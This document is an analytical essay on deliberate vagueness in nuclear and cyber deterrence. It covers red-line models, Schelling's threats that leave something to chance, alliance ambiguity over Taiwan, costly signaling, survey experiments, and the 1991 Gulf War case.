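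A common method is the fait accompli, in which a state seizes something limited and hopes that the other side will accept the loss. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates it with a robbery. An armed criminal can shoot a man and take his wallet, or demand the wallet at gunpoint. In a fait accompli, he just grabs the wallet and bets that the victim will not attack him to get it back.

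An attacker can also advance in small steps. This is usually called *salami tactics*, a term that goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut off his rivals "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's description of an aggressor who can "begin his intrusion on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then increase it gradually.

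Altman's research gives much less support to the premise that an unknown line makes every attack risky. He collected data on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries' main territories or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. Gray areas made it easier to gain territory without provoking a war, and so made seizures more likely. Of the 36 island seizures he counted, only the one in the Falklands led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim. This is probably because an unclear line lets the attacker deny having crossed it and gives the defender an excuse not to fight.

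These data have limits as evidence about nuclear threats. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. The attackers had little reason to fear a catastrophic response. The gray areas also came from geography, whereas a government that practices deliberate vagueness chooses not to disclose what would trigger a response. The two-thirds figure covers only seizures that took place, so it does not by itself show how often states left an unclear border alone. Still, the pattern has lasted. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's new book shows that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued.

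Altman also writes that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea" and that tripwires are often a better tool than announcing more red lines. A tripwire is a force stationed where an attacker would have to fight it, as Western troops were in West Berlin. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that an adversary can ignore an announced line, which forces the government to act or look weak, and that a public threat can provoke resistance.

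### Guessing at a nuclear threshold

An adversary that fears grave losses may limit an attack instead of abandoning it. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, a book chapter on states without nuclear weapons that confront a nuclear-armed opponent, describes this kind of calculation. The weaker state limits its own actions and gambles that they fall below the opponent's threshold for nuclear use. It may also choose a strategy that would give the opponent less to gain or more to lose from using nuclear weapons.

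India did something similar in September 2016. Pakistan had threatened to use short-range nuclear weapons first, even against a limited conventional offensive. After four militants attacked an Indian army camp at Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir, Indian forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and struck camps on the Pakistani side. According to South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, India was willing to cross Pakistan's line against the use of force, but deliberately kept the operation well below the scale that might provoke a nuclear response.

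Nuclear risk appears to have restrained India more in 1999. Pakistani troops had occupied positions on the Indian side of the line near Kargil, and India attacked them as soon as it discovered them but kept the fighting local. In 1965, it had answered a similar infiltration by invading Pakistani Punjab. According to South Asian Voices, several scholars credit Pakistan's nuclear weapons for the difference. In both 1999 and 2016, the danger of nuclear war limited what India did without stopping it from using force.

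This evidence supports a narrower premise than the argument needs. States try to avoid nuclear retaliation, but they also estimate for themselves where a threshold lies, and may consider small attacks safe even when a government has tried to make them look dangerous.

### Doubt about intentions and the chance of losing control

Schelling, an economist whose work shaped deterrence theory, thought the threat "we may retaliate" was usually weak. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he argued that a government should as a rule threaten that it *will* act (Schelling, 1980). A government that says "may" admits that it can still choose not to act, so the opponent can doubt that it would choose a war that would hurt both sides. If the opponent attacks and nothing happens, it has confirmed its suspicion that the government would stay out if it had the choice.

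Schelling made an exception for the "threat that leaves something to chance", which the government does not fully control. In a crisis, forces on high alert may act on a false alarm, a subordinate may use delegated authority, or a small war may grow in ways neither side foresees. An aggressor has to worry about these dangers even if it is certain that its opponent wants peace. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes believable, because the boat may overturn whether he wants it to or not.

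People who say vagueness will "keep the enemy guessing" often combine doubt about what a leader would choose with the risk that events will escape the leader's control. Schelling thought the idea made sense only so long as "we are not trying to keep him guessing about our own motivation". A statement that the United States "could" consider nuclear use in undefined circumstances leaves the choice with the president, so by itself it creates doubt about intentions. A government cannot add the risk of losing control just by announcing it. Schelling joked that nobody could tell an enemy that yesterday one was 2% ready for all-out war and today it was 7%. The government would have to make everyone less sure of avoiding a war through its actions, such as moving troops into a disputed area.

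The difference also matters after an attack that goes unpunished. If a crisis passes without an accidental war, the aggressor has little reason to think it overestimated the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. But if a government considers retaliating and decides against it, the aggressor learns something about that government's preferences.

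Threatening a risk instead of a certainty is also less dangerous if the threat fails. In Schelling's example, a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the opponent goes ahead anyway, the government still has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping the war, but so does the opponent, which weakens the threat.

The US Army strategist Kristofer Seibt applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan. A war between China and the United States could spread to Japan and South Korea, or lead to nuclear use, without either government planning it. Chinese leaders might therefore hold back even if they doubted that Washington wanted to fight. Seibt finds the logic sound but calls the strategy "deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable", because it depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think an uncontrolled war would be and how confident they are that they could keep a war under control.

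### A model of a hidden line

A small model shows when withholding a line works better than announcing it. Suppose an attacker can choose the severity of an attack, *s*, from 0 (no attack) to 1 (the worst possible attack). The attacker gains 10*s* from the attack. If *s* reaches the defender's line, the defender retaliates and the attacker loses *C*.

If the line is announced at 0.6, an attacker can gain almost 6 without being punished by attacking just below it. An attacker that crosses the line may as well use full severity, since the punishment is the same, and this yields 10 − *C*. The attacker therefore does better by staying below the line whenever *C* is greater than 4.

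Now suppose that the defender says nothing, and the attacker thinks that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. An attack of severity 0.3 then has a 30% chance of bringing retaliation, and in general the chance is equal to *s*. The attacker's expected payoff is

*10s − C × s = (10 − C)s*

If *C* is greater than 10, any attack loses on average, so the attacker does nothing. If *C* is less than 10, the payoff rises with severity, so the attacker attacks at full severity.

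| Cost of retaliation | Line announced at 0.6 | Line unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 | Full-severity attack | Full-severity attack |
| Between 4 and 10 | Attack just below 0.6 | Full-severity attack |
| More than 10 | Attack just below 0.6 | No attack |

If retaliation reduces the attacker's payoff by 12, vagueness is better for the defender because it prevents an attack that an announced line would have allowed. If retaliation reduces the payoff by only 8, vagueness is worse, because the attacker attacks at full severity and still comes out 2 ahead after certain retaliation. With an announced line at 0.6, the same attacker would have stayed just below that severity, where it could gain almost 6 without retaliation.

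A known line works at the lower cost because the attacker benefits from stopping. Altman and Powers used similar reasoning in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. They opposed imposing sanctions in advance and recommended making clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it did not.

The model assumes that the attacker controls severity exactly, cares only about its average payoff, and attacks once. It also assumes that the attacker's gain rises in proportion to severity, that retaliation does the attacker the same harm whatever the size of the attack, and that the defender always knows who attacked and always retaliates if the attack reaches the line. An attacker that especially dislikes gambling would be easier to deter with an unstated line when the harm from retaliation is a little below 10, but only if it also dislikes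 the certain punishment that follows a full-severity attack.

The most important assumption is that the attacker thinks the line could lie anywhere, even at a very low severity. Suppose instead that the attacker is sure nobody would retaliate against anything below 0.6, and is uncertain only about the range from 0.6 to 1. Attacks below 0.6 then carry no risk of retaliation, as with an announced line. Above 0.6 the risk rises two and a half times as fast as before, so at any cost greater than 4 the attacker stops there. The outcome is the same as with an announced line, so vagueness gives the defender no advantage.

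At a cost of 12, a defender could do better than 0.6 by announcing a line at 0.1, if the attacker believed it. The usual objection is that nobody would believe a threat of devastating retaliation for minor harm. But an attacker who would not believe a low line if it were announced has little reason to fear the same line when it is unstated. Vagueness therefore helps only if it makes low thresholds more believable than announcing them would.

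### What one unpunished attack reveals

An unstated line also becomes less vague with experience. Suppose retaliation would reduce an attacker's payoff by 12, and someone misjudges the situation and carries out an attack of severity 0.3. If the defender does not retaliate, other attackers can infer that the line is above 0.3. Attacks up to that severity now appear safe, and one of exactly 0.3 gains 3. More severe attacks have a lower expected payoff. One of severity 0.5 has a two-in-seven chance of bringing retaliation, so its expected payoff is about 1.6. Attackers will therefore settle at 0.3, and the defender will in effect have a red line there that it did not choose.

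An attacker that expects a second opportunity has a reason to test the defender. A first attack of severity 0.3 loses 0.6 on average, so a one-time attacker would not try it. But there is a 70% chance that it goes unpunished, and the attacker can then repeat it safely for a gain of 3. That opportunity adds 2.1 on average, so the two attacks together gain 1.5. An unstated line may therefore not prevent repeated attacks, even when the punishment is severe enough to prevent any single attack. It may still limit the damage, because an announced line at 0.6 would allow two attacks, each almost twice as severe.

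All of this assumes that the line stays in the same place, as it would if it reflected the defender's settled preferences. If retaliation depended on chance each time, as in Schelling's exception, an attacker who went unpunished the first time would learn nothing about the risk of attacking again. A second attack of severity 0.3 would carry the same 30% risk, and the attacker would again lose 0.6 on average.

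### Concealed arsenals

Economists have also modeled vagueness about whether a state has a weapon at all. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, consider a big power facing a small one that can try to acquire weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. The big power may be a dove, which never wants to attack; a hawk, which always does; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed.

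If inspectors reveal everything, an opportunist attacks a small country that turns out to be unarmed. The small country therefore has a strong reason to arm, and in the cases that Baliga and Sjöström study, it always tries to. If it can hide its capabilities, some opportunists hold back because they are unsure whether it is armed. The small country then needs the weapons less, and if they are expensive enough, it sometimes does without them.

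Saddam Hussein appears to have relied on this effect. By the late 1990s he no longer had weapons of mass destruction. When he told his inner circle this, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. The doubt did not stop the United States from invading in 2003.

A country that has succeeded in arming also stays silent in the model. There is a small chance that its leader is what Baliga and Sjöström call a "crazy" type, who might share the weapons with terrorists. If the country revealed an arsenal, the big power might take this as evidence of such a leader and attack.

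When weapons are expensive enough, even the big power prefers concealment, whatever its type, because concealment makes the small country less likely to arm. When weapons are cheaper, concealment does less to discourage arming, and some opportunists prefer inspections. Hawks and doves never gain from inspections, because the results would not change what they do.

Concealment does not always benefit the small country. It leads some of the more hesitant opportunists to hold back even when the country is unarmed, but it also leads some of the more determined ones to attack when the country is armed, a mistake that inspections would have prevented. Whether the small country gains depends on how common each type is, and Baliga and Sjöström find cases in which concealment helps the big power and harms the small country.

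Later work on unfinished nuclear programs is similarly cautious. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists doubt as one of three ways such a program can deter, but describes this path to security as "rife with obstacles".

The model gives deterrence by doubt a sound theoretical basis, but it applies poorly to the doctrines of large nuclear powers. Nobody doubts that the United States or Russia has nuclear weapons, and neither would need to build its first one if it specified what would trigger their use. The model fits better where an attacker cannot tell whether a country has a particular cyber or anti-satellite weapon to strike back with.

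### One promise and two audiences

A government may also be vague to restrain a friend. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson examined 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member. In 74, the parties promised to defend an ally no matter what. In 139, they promised help only under certain conditions, such as if an outsider had started the war. The remaining 46, or 18%, were "ambiguous", meaning the signatories had no automatic obligation to intervene.

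Benson explains much of this variation by moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. A country with a firm guarantee may provoke its enemy. In 1954, after Communist China shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy, the Eisenhower administration signed a treaty that committed it to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. The treaty left coverage of the small islands close to the mainland to later "mutual agreement". US officials feared that a firm promise to defend those islands would let the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, draw the United States into a war on the mainland. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty".

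Schelling criticized the American treatment of Quemoy, arguing that any loophole an enemy could see would weaken the threat. Benson replies that this reasoning leaves out the ally. If the possibility of American help was enough to deter China, and doubt about that help made Chiang more careful, a firmer promise could have made war more likely. Benson's count shows that governments often write vague commitments, but not whether those commitments prevented wars.

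US policy on Taiwan still has this double purpose, which RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls "dual deterrence". The two aims seem to conflict, because anything that makes China think American intervention less likely should also make it less afraid to attack. In the formal model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, however, the best deterrent is a promise so unclear that China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan behaves as if it would not.

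The model relies on a kind of uncertainty associated with the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain this. Someone who avoids the second urn when betting on red because they think it holds fewer than 50 red balls should prefer that urn when betting on black. People who avoid it in both cases are reacting to not knowing the odds.

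Cautious governments could react to an unclear promise in the same way, each planning for the possibility that is worst for itself. Deliberate vagueness can then deter more than a known chance of intervention. Suppose the chance of American intervention could be anything from 20% to 80%. China would plan for 80% and Taiwan for 20%. If conquering Taiwan were worth 10 to China and a war with the United States meant a loss of 15, the expected loss at 80% would be 12, and China would hold back. If Washington had announced that the chance was exactly 50%, the expected loss would be only 7.5, and China would attack.

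The effect disappears if the two sides are optimistic. *Ambiguity causes conflict*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that unclear commitments lead to war because each side reads them in its own favor. It starts from a standard result in the theory of war, that two governments that agree on their chances of winning should both prefer a compromise that reflects those chances, because it saves them the cost of fighting. They may fail to reach a compromise if each is too confident. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning everything, and war would cost each a tenth of the prize, both will demand at least 60%, and no division can satisfy both.

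The essay's main example is Britain's loose understanding with France before 1914. German leaders thought Britain would probably stay out of a war on the continent, while the French expected help. The essay describes the same pattern in Poland in 1939 and Ukraine in 2022. Its account of what leaders believed is an inference in each case, and other causes were clearly at work. But the British case is a serious problem for the Taiwan model, because Germany and France each planned for the British response it preferred, while the model depends on each side planning for the response it does not want. Benson notes that many historians blame British foreign secretary Edward Grey's vagueness for failing to prevent escalation.

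In the Taiwan model, vagueness is the best strategy only for a great power that is clearly stronger than its rival. If China became about as powerful as the United States and could also offer Taiwan protection, the United States would have to promise Taiwan firm protection to keep it from changing sides. The paper uses this result to explain why Washington was about to abandon its policy of vagueness, but US officials were still reaffirming that policy in June 2026.

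### From territory to technology

The premise about future weapons is true, and it is a good reason to define triggers by effect. But it is a weak reason to be vaguer about that effect than the difficulty of measuring harm requires. The line in the model is a level of severity, so a line announced at 0.6 applies to a weapon invented tomorrow as well as to a missile.

Clear triggers are nevertheless hard to write, even for a familiar danger involving one island and one likely attacker. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* concludes that to shift to clarity, the United States would have to define specific triggers, especially for a blockade or for pressure short of war, and specify what response it was promising.

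Governments that want to stop a rival from acquiring a technology, rather than from using it, also have to choose among imperfect lines. Altman and Miller studied this problem in nuclear proliferation, where a government might set its red line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Each line leaves a country some way to advance its program while limiting the punishment it faces.

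An attacker using new technology often cannot control the amount of harm as precisely as one seizing land. This weakens the claim that a clear line invites attacks just short of it. Suppose the severity of a cyberattack may fall anywhere within 0.2 of the level the attacker intends. With a line announced at 0.6 and a cost of 8 or 12, the attacker does best to aim for 0.4, because aiming higher adds more risk than gain. The clear line therefore produces some of the caution that vagueness is supposed to produce. Soldiers occupying an island need less of a margin because they can stop at a particular beach.

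Attribution matters more for cyberattacks than for most invasions, and uncertainty about it weakens an unstated line sooner than an announced one. If the defender identifies the attacker only three times out of four, the expected punishment falls from 12 to 9. In the model, this drop is enough to move the attacker from no attack to a full-severity attack if the line is unstated. An announced line at 0.6 would hold until the chance of identification fell to one in three.

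The attacker's doubt about the response also depends on the technology's history. No state has answered a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so an attacker can reasonably assume that a cyberattack no more harmful than past ones will not provoke a nuclear response. A weapon with no history of use leaves more doubt. That doubt is smaller if the attacker expects the defender to judge the weapon by its effects, because the attacker can then look at how the defender responded to similar harm from older weapons.

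The moral hazard argument for vagueness applies to emerging technology threats only when a government is protecting other countries rather than its own territory. An ally that expected American retaliation for any serious cyberattack might spend less on securing its own networks, much as Taiwan might spend less on defense if it had a firm guarantee.

Schelling's exception applies most directly to attacks on early-warning systems and nuclear command and control. He listed a peacetime campaign to jam early-warning radar among the hostile acts he thought too small for massive retaliation, and he suggested that a government might consider answering such acts by deliberately creating a small shared risk of general war. Interference with warning systems can create some of that risk without any decision by the defender, because officials who cannot see whether missiles are coming are more likely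 to make a mistake. An attacker that understands this has a reason for restraint even if the defender's doctrine does not mention the systems. But it must also know that the systems it is attacking serve nuclear forces, which it cannot learn from a vague doctrine.

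## Whether a vague threat is believed

Retaliation deters only if the other side expects it. In the model of an unstated line, retaliation followed any attack that was severe enough, but a real attacker has to judge whether it would. A threat's credibility is how strongly the attacker believes that the government would carry it out.

Sagan lists five things that affect whether an adversary believes a threat: the interests the threatening state has at stake, the harm it could suffer from counter-retaliation, its leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to its reputation if it did nothing. An adversary can estimate most of these before a crisis begins. A leader's statement should not change those estimates, because the adversary knows that the leader has a reason to exaggerate. In Sagan's account, a statement affects only the last item, by making it more embarrassing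 to do nothing. A vaguer statement is likely to have a smaller effect.

### When a bluffer could say the same

Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 20% chance that a government would answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The government then announces that it might do so. If any government in its position would say this, whether or not it meant it, the adversary should keep its estimate at 20%. Suppose instead that a government that meant it would always make the announcement, while a bluffing government would make it only one time in four. The adversary should then raise its estimate to 50%, solely because a bluffing government is less likely to make the announcement.

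A costly signal is a statement or act with consequences that a state would not accept if it were bluffing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls costly signaling the most famous solution to the problem that nobody can credibly reveal private intentions when others know there is an incentive to bluff.

Some scholars think that words alone can be informative. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that making a threat is dangerous because it changes how other states see the threatener's intentions. A threatened neighbor may arm, look for allies or strike first. A government that cares little about an issue would rather avoid these responses, so a government's willingness to threaten reveals something about its resolve. There is some experimental evidence that threats need not be public to work. In a survey of 1,203 US citizens, both private and public threats made respondents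 think a country more likely to stand firm, and public threats were only slightly more effective.

Trager's argument applies better to a new threat than to wording that one administration copies from another. When the Pentagon listed civilian infrastructure and warning systems in 2018, it risked alarming Russia and China and provoking criticism at home, so the list was at least weak evidence that officials cared about those targets. Repeating "extreme circumstances" for the third time carries little of that risk. Trager also finds that war can occur because states that are willing to fight choose not to say so, so an adversary would be unwise to treat a government's silence as proof that it will not act.

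### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they fail to act. The usual example is a public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning, and political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by paying for something now, such as a troop mobilization.

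Suppose that retaliating would leave a government 10 units worse off than accepting an attack. Without any commitment, it would accept the attack, and an adversary that knows this will not be deterred. If the government has promised to retaliate, and breaking that promise would leave it 12 units worse off, retaliating becomes the better choice and the threat is believable.

Sunk costs do not change that later choice, because the money is gone whether or not the government retaliates. They work by revealing how much the government values what it is protecting. Suppose a deployment costs 5 and would prevent an attack. A government that puts that value at 8 would pay for the deployment, but one that puts it at 3 would not. An adversary that sees the deployment can conclude that it faces the more determined government.

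In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands with a promise or by paying for a deployment. They do better on average with a promise because it costs nothing if the adversary backs off, whereas a government has to pay for a deployment even if it succeeds. However, a promise creates a greater risk of war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) adds that mobilizing troops is expensive but also improves a state's chances of winning, which makes it more willing to fight. When a model includes both effects, leaders can bluff.

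A threat is easier to believe if the government would visibly break its word by not acting, or if it spent heavily to make the threat. A vague doctrine provides little of either kind of evidence. If a government says that it might consider nuclear use in extreme circumstances, nobody can later prove that the circumstances were extreme enough and that it broke its word. Publishing the statement also costs almost nothing. A nuclear arsenal is expensive, but a state would want one to deter nuclear attack anyway, so owning it reveals little about how the state would respond to malicious software or an attack on a satellite.

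Russia's war in Ukraine shows that observers can learn much more from actions than from words. Media reports suggested that Russian leaders made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that most of these were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the operational status of Russia's nuclear forces. The exception was in late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for possible nuclear use. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The agencies were responding to a military situation and to signs of preparation, which a published doctrine cannot provide.

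### Leaders keep their options open

Fearon's account implies that leaders should want to bind themselves. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence of this in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases the theory should have explained easily, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain issued a clear ultimatum with a show of force. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters cared more about whether a policy was wise than about whether it matched what the leader had said earlier.

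Leaders also rarely made the kind of threat that would test the theory. Snyder and Borghard cite an older comparison of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that committed a leader to anything he was not already committed to. Leaders usually left open when, where and how they would respond, and often which acts would trigger a response. A leader who later wanted to back out could say that the threat had not covered the opponent's action, or that he had already carried it out through a boycott or a larger defense budget.

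In the introduction to a book on Cold War commitments, Reiter (2025) similarly argues that states avoid binding promises because these could draw them into the wrong war, and that the prospect of nuclear war makes them especially reluctant.

Even when a threat is explicit, the public does not always punish a leader much for failing to carry it out. President Obama had warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line, but he did not attack after Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin in August 2013. The political scientist Albert Wolf notes that the American public largely approved of that decision. As a counterexample, he cites Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, whose failure to carry out his threats during the 2006 war in Lebanon contributed to his government's fall. Snyder and Borghard would expect such punishment mainly where the public already favored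 a hard line.

This research weakens one criticism of deliberate vagueness, because if voters rarely punish a leader for abandoning an explicit threat, a leader who makes a vague one gives up less credibility than Fearon's model suggests. But it does not make vague threats more believable. An adversary that knows why leaders like loopholes can expect them to use one, and Snyder and Borghard acknowledge that a loophole the opponent foresees may reduce a threat's bargaining value. They also studied threats made during crises. Doctrines published years earlier probably bind a government even less.

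### Experiments with vague and explicit threats

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a threat's wording, which historical cases cannot do. In one experiment, 1,001 American adults read about a fictional president facing North Korea. Some saw only an announcement that a chemical attack might be coming. Others also saw a vague threat that used Perry's phrase "absolutely overwhelming" to describe the response and added that all military options were on the table. A third group saw an explicit nuclear threat. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 US troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

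When the response was conventional, the president's approval was not significantly lower after a vague threat than after no threat (*p* = 0.63; values below 0.05 are usually considered significant). It was significantly lower after an explicit nuclear threat (*p* < 0.001). After a vague threat, respondents also disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not.

In a follow-up with 151 people, those who read the vague threat thought nuclear use about as likely as did those who read the explicit one, though the sample was too small to exclude a moderate difference. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that Americans can recognize a nuclear threat in vague wording without holding the president to it. That makes it easier for presidents to back down, but by Fearon's logic it also gives an adversary reason to doubt their threats.

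British respondents were more likely to believe an explicit threat than a vague one. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 UK citizens in September 2023 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024 about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All respondents first read a vague warning from President Putin against striking Russian forces there, then an explicit threat to answer such a strike with at least one nuclear weapon. After the explicit threat, the share of the public who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%.

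The effect on members of Parliament was much smaller. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34% after the vague warning and about four percentage points higher after the explicit threat. Their opposition to defying Putin increased by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. These figures are more useful because members of Parliament are closer to the people who would make the decision.

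Both results probably overstate how much the wording matters. The vague warning did not mention nuclear weapons and implied only that Russian radar and satellites might detect an attack. The explicit version came with confirmation from British and American intelligence agencies that Putin had given the order, so respondents were reacting to evidence of preparations as well as to clearer language. The explicit threat also had drawbacks for Russia, because it made the British public see Russia as more threatening and increased their support for a large rise in defense spending.

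In another experiment, which left out nuclear threats, people also found precise threats more credible than imprecise ones. They found leaders less credible when those leaders justified a threat by appealing to their reputation, which fits poorly with the theory that reputation makes threats believable.

Clearer promises can also have mixed effects on an ally. Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity*, ran two survey experiments in Taiwan. Respondents were more willing to fight a Chinese invasion if US military support was certain than if the United States hesitated. But certainty of US support increased the share likely to back independence after a Chinese attack from about 39% to about 47%. The experiments did not measure what leaders in Beijing would believe.

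### The problem of proportion

A threat to respond with nuclear weapons to an attack that killed few people is hard to believe, however it is worded. The retaliating government would have to accept international condemnation, the possible loss of allies and, if the attacker also had nuclear weapons, the risk of destruction in return, all to punish harm it had already survived.

American strategists faced the problem in 1954, when Secretary of State Dulles announced the policy of massive retaliation. Reiter describes the policy as a threat of general nuclear war in response to even minor aggression against American allies. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, carrying out the threat would have been national suicide. Schelling and others doubted that a president would accept that to avoid surrendering a small piece of an ally's territory, and they expected Soviet leaders to doubt it too.

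A state that makes a vague threat avoids promising an absurd response, which is an advantage over massive retaliation. But the attacker still has to guess the response, and it will probably guess one that fits the damage. If it expects its operation to disable some computers and kill nobody, it has little reason to think the defender would choose the most extreme of its unstated options.

The US response to NotPetya supports that guess. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released this malicious software in Ukraine, and it spread around the world, halting ports, factories and hospital systems. A US official later put the damage at about $10 billion. On February 15, 2018, less than two weeks after the Pentagon listed attacks on infrastructure among possible grounds for nuclear use, the White House called NotPetya the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised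 "international consequences". The Treasury imposed sanctions a month later. Attackers could see that economic damage on this scale was not enough to bring even a conventional military response. But NotPetya caused few if any known deaths, so the response does not show how Washington would treat a cyberattack that killed thousands.

How credible a vague nuclear threat is depends heavily on the size of the attack it is meant to deter. Such a threat is most credible against mass killing or the destruction of nuclear forces, because attackers would most expect nuclear retaliation in these cases even without a doctrine. For moderate attacks, the threat would have to rely more on its wording to persuade the attacker, and there is only weak evidence that wording can do this.

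### Iraq in 1991

Officials have often cited the Gulf War as proof that a vague nuclear threat works. Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons and had used them frequently against Iran in the 1980s, but it did not use them against the US-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. In 1995 officers at US Strategic Command pointed to this success as a reason to keep plans for nuclear retaliation against chemical and biological threats.

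The main written threat was a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein, which Secretary of State James Baker took to a meeting with Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva on January 9, 1991. Bush said that day that Aziz had refused to carry the letter to Saddam, and that Iraq's ambassador in Washington had too (*The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis*, 1991). Aziz complained that it did not address Saddam with proper respect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*. The White House published the text three days later, after Congress had authorized the war.

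The letter, published in Bush (1991), *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned Iraq against chemical or biological attacks, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and terrorist attacks on members of the coalition. For any of these acts, Bush wrote, "you and your country will pay a terrible price". He did not mention nuclear weapons or distinguish between a gas attack on thousands of soldiers and a fire at an oil well.

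Baker was more specific in person, telling Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as liberate Kuwait. He added that Americans would demand vengeance and that "we have the means to exact it". In his memoirs, Baker wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons.

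Bush had already ruled out such retaliation at a Camp David meeting on December 24, 1990. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that they had avoided even unspoken nuclear threats because it is "bad practice to threaten something you have no intention of carrying out". This claim is difficult to reconcile with Baker's account, although they also admitted leaving the matter ambiguous in public.

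Other officials made the threat sound stronger than the policy. Walter Boomer, who commanded the US Marines in the region, promised "something worse, something terrible" when asked how the coalition would respond to a chemical attack, and later admitted that he had made it up. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney raised the possibility that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons. Iraqi leaders heard several threats, some from people who did not know what the president had decided.

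Iraq committed two of the three acts the letter warned against. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks against US targets, and Iraqi forces set fire to oil wells across Kuwait. The coalition did not use nuclear weapons, and it left Saddam in power. Since the letter made the same threat for all three acts, Iraq's behavior is hard to explain as simple obedience.

Several Iraqi officials later said that the nuclear threat had deterred Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons. Wafic al-Samarrai, the wartime head of military intelligence, said he and others had told Saddam that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. When UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials in 1995 with evidence that Iraq had built biological warheads, the officials said they had held the warheads back because of the American warning. Aziz was more guarded. He said in a 1996 television interview, quoted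 in Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War*, that it "was not wise" to use such weapons against such an enemy.

Sagan gives good reasons to distrust these accounts. By 1995 Iraq was trying to win sympathy abroad, and presenting itself as a victim of nuclear threats helped. Saddam also had to explain his restraint to his own commanders, and wanting to spare Iraqis a nuclear attack would have made him look better than fear of losing power.

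Later evidence from Saddam does not settle the matter. Baker said that Saddam, when questioned after his capture in 2003, recalled the substance of the warning in Geneva. But an article carried by MTV Lebanon (2013), which draws on his interrogations and on recordings of his meetings, concludes that he held back his chemical weapons because he was saving them for a final emergency, not because of vague nuclear threats. An American march on Baghdad might have been such an emergency, but the coalition stopped well short of the city.

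Other explanations do not depend on a nuclear threat. Saddam may have feared that a chemical attack would turn a war over Kuwait into a war to remove him, as Baker had explicitly warned. Iraqi forces may also have been unable to use the weapons effectively, because of technical problems or because coalition aircraft had disrupted them. According to the Washington Institute, captured documents and recordings show that even together, these explanations and fear of nuclear retaliation do not fully account for Iraq's decision not to use chemical weapons.

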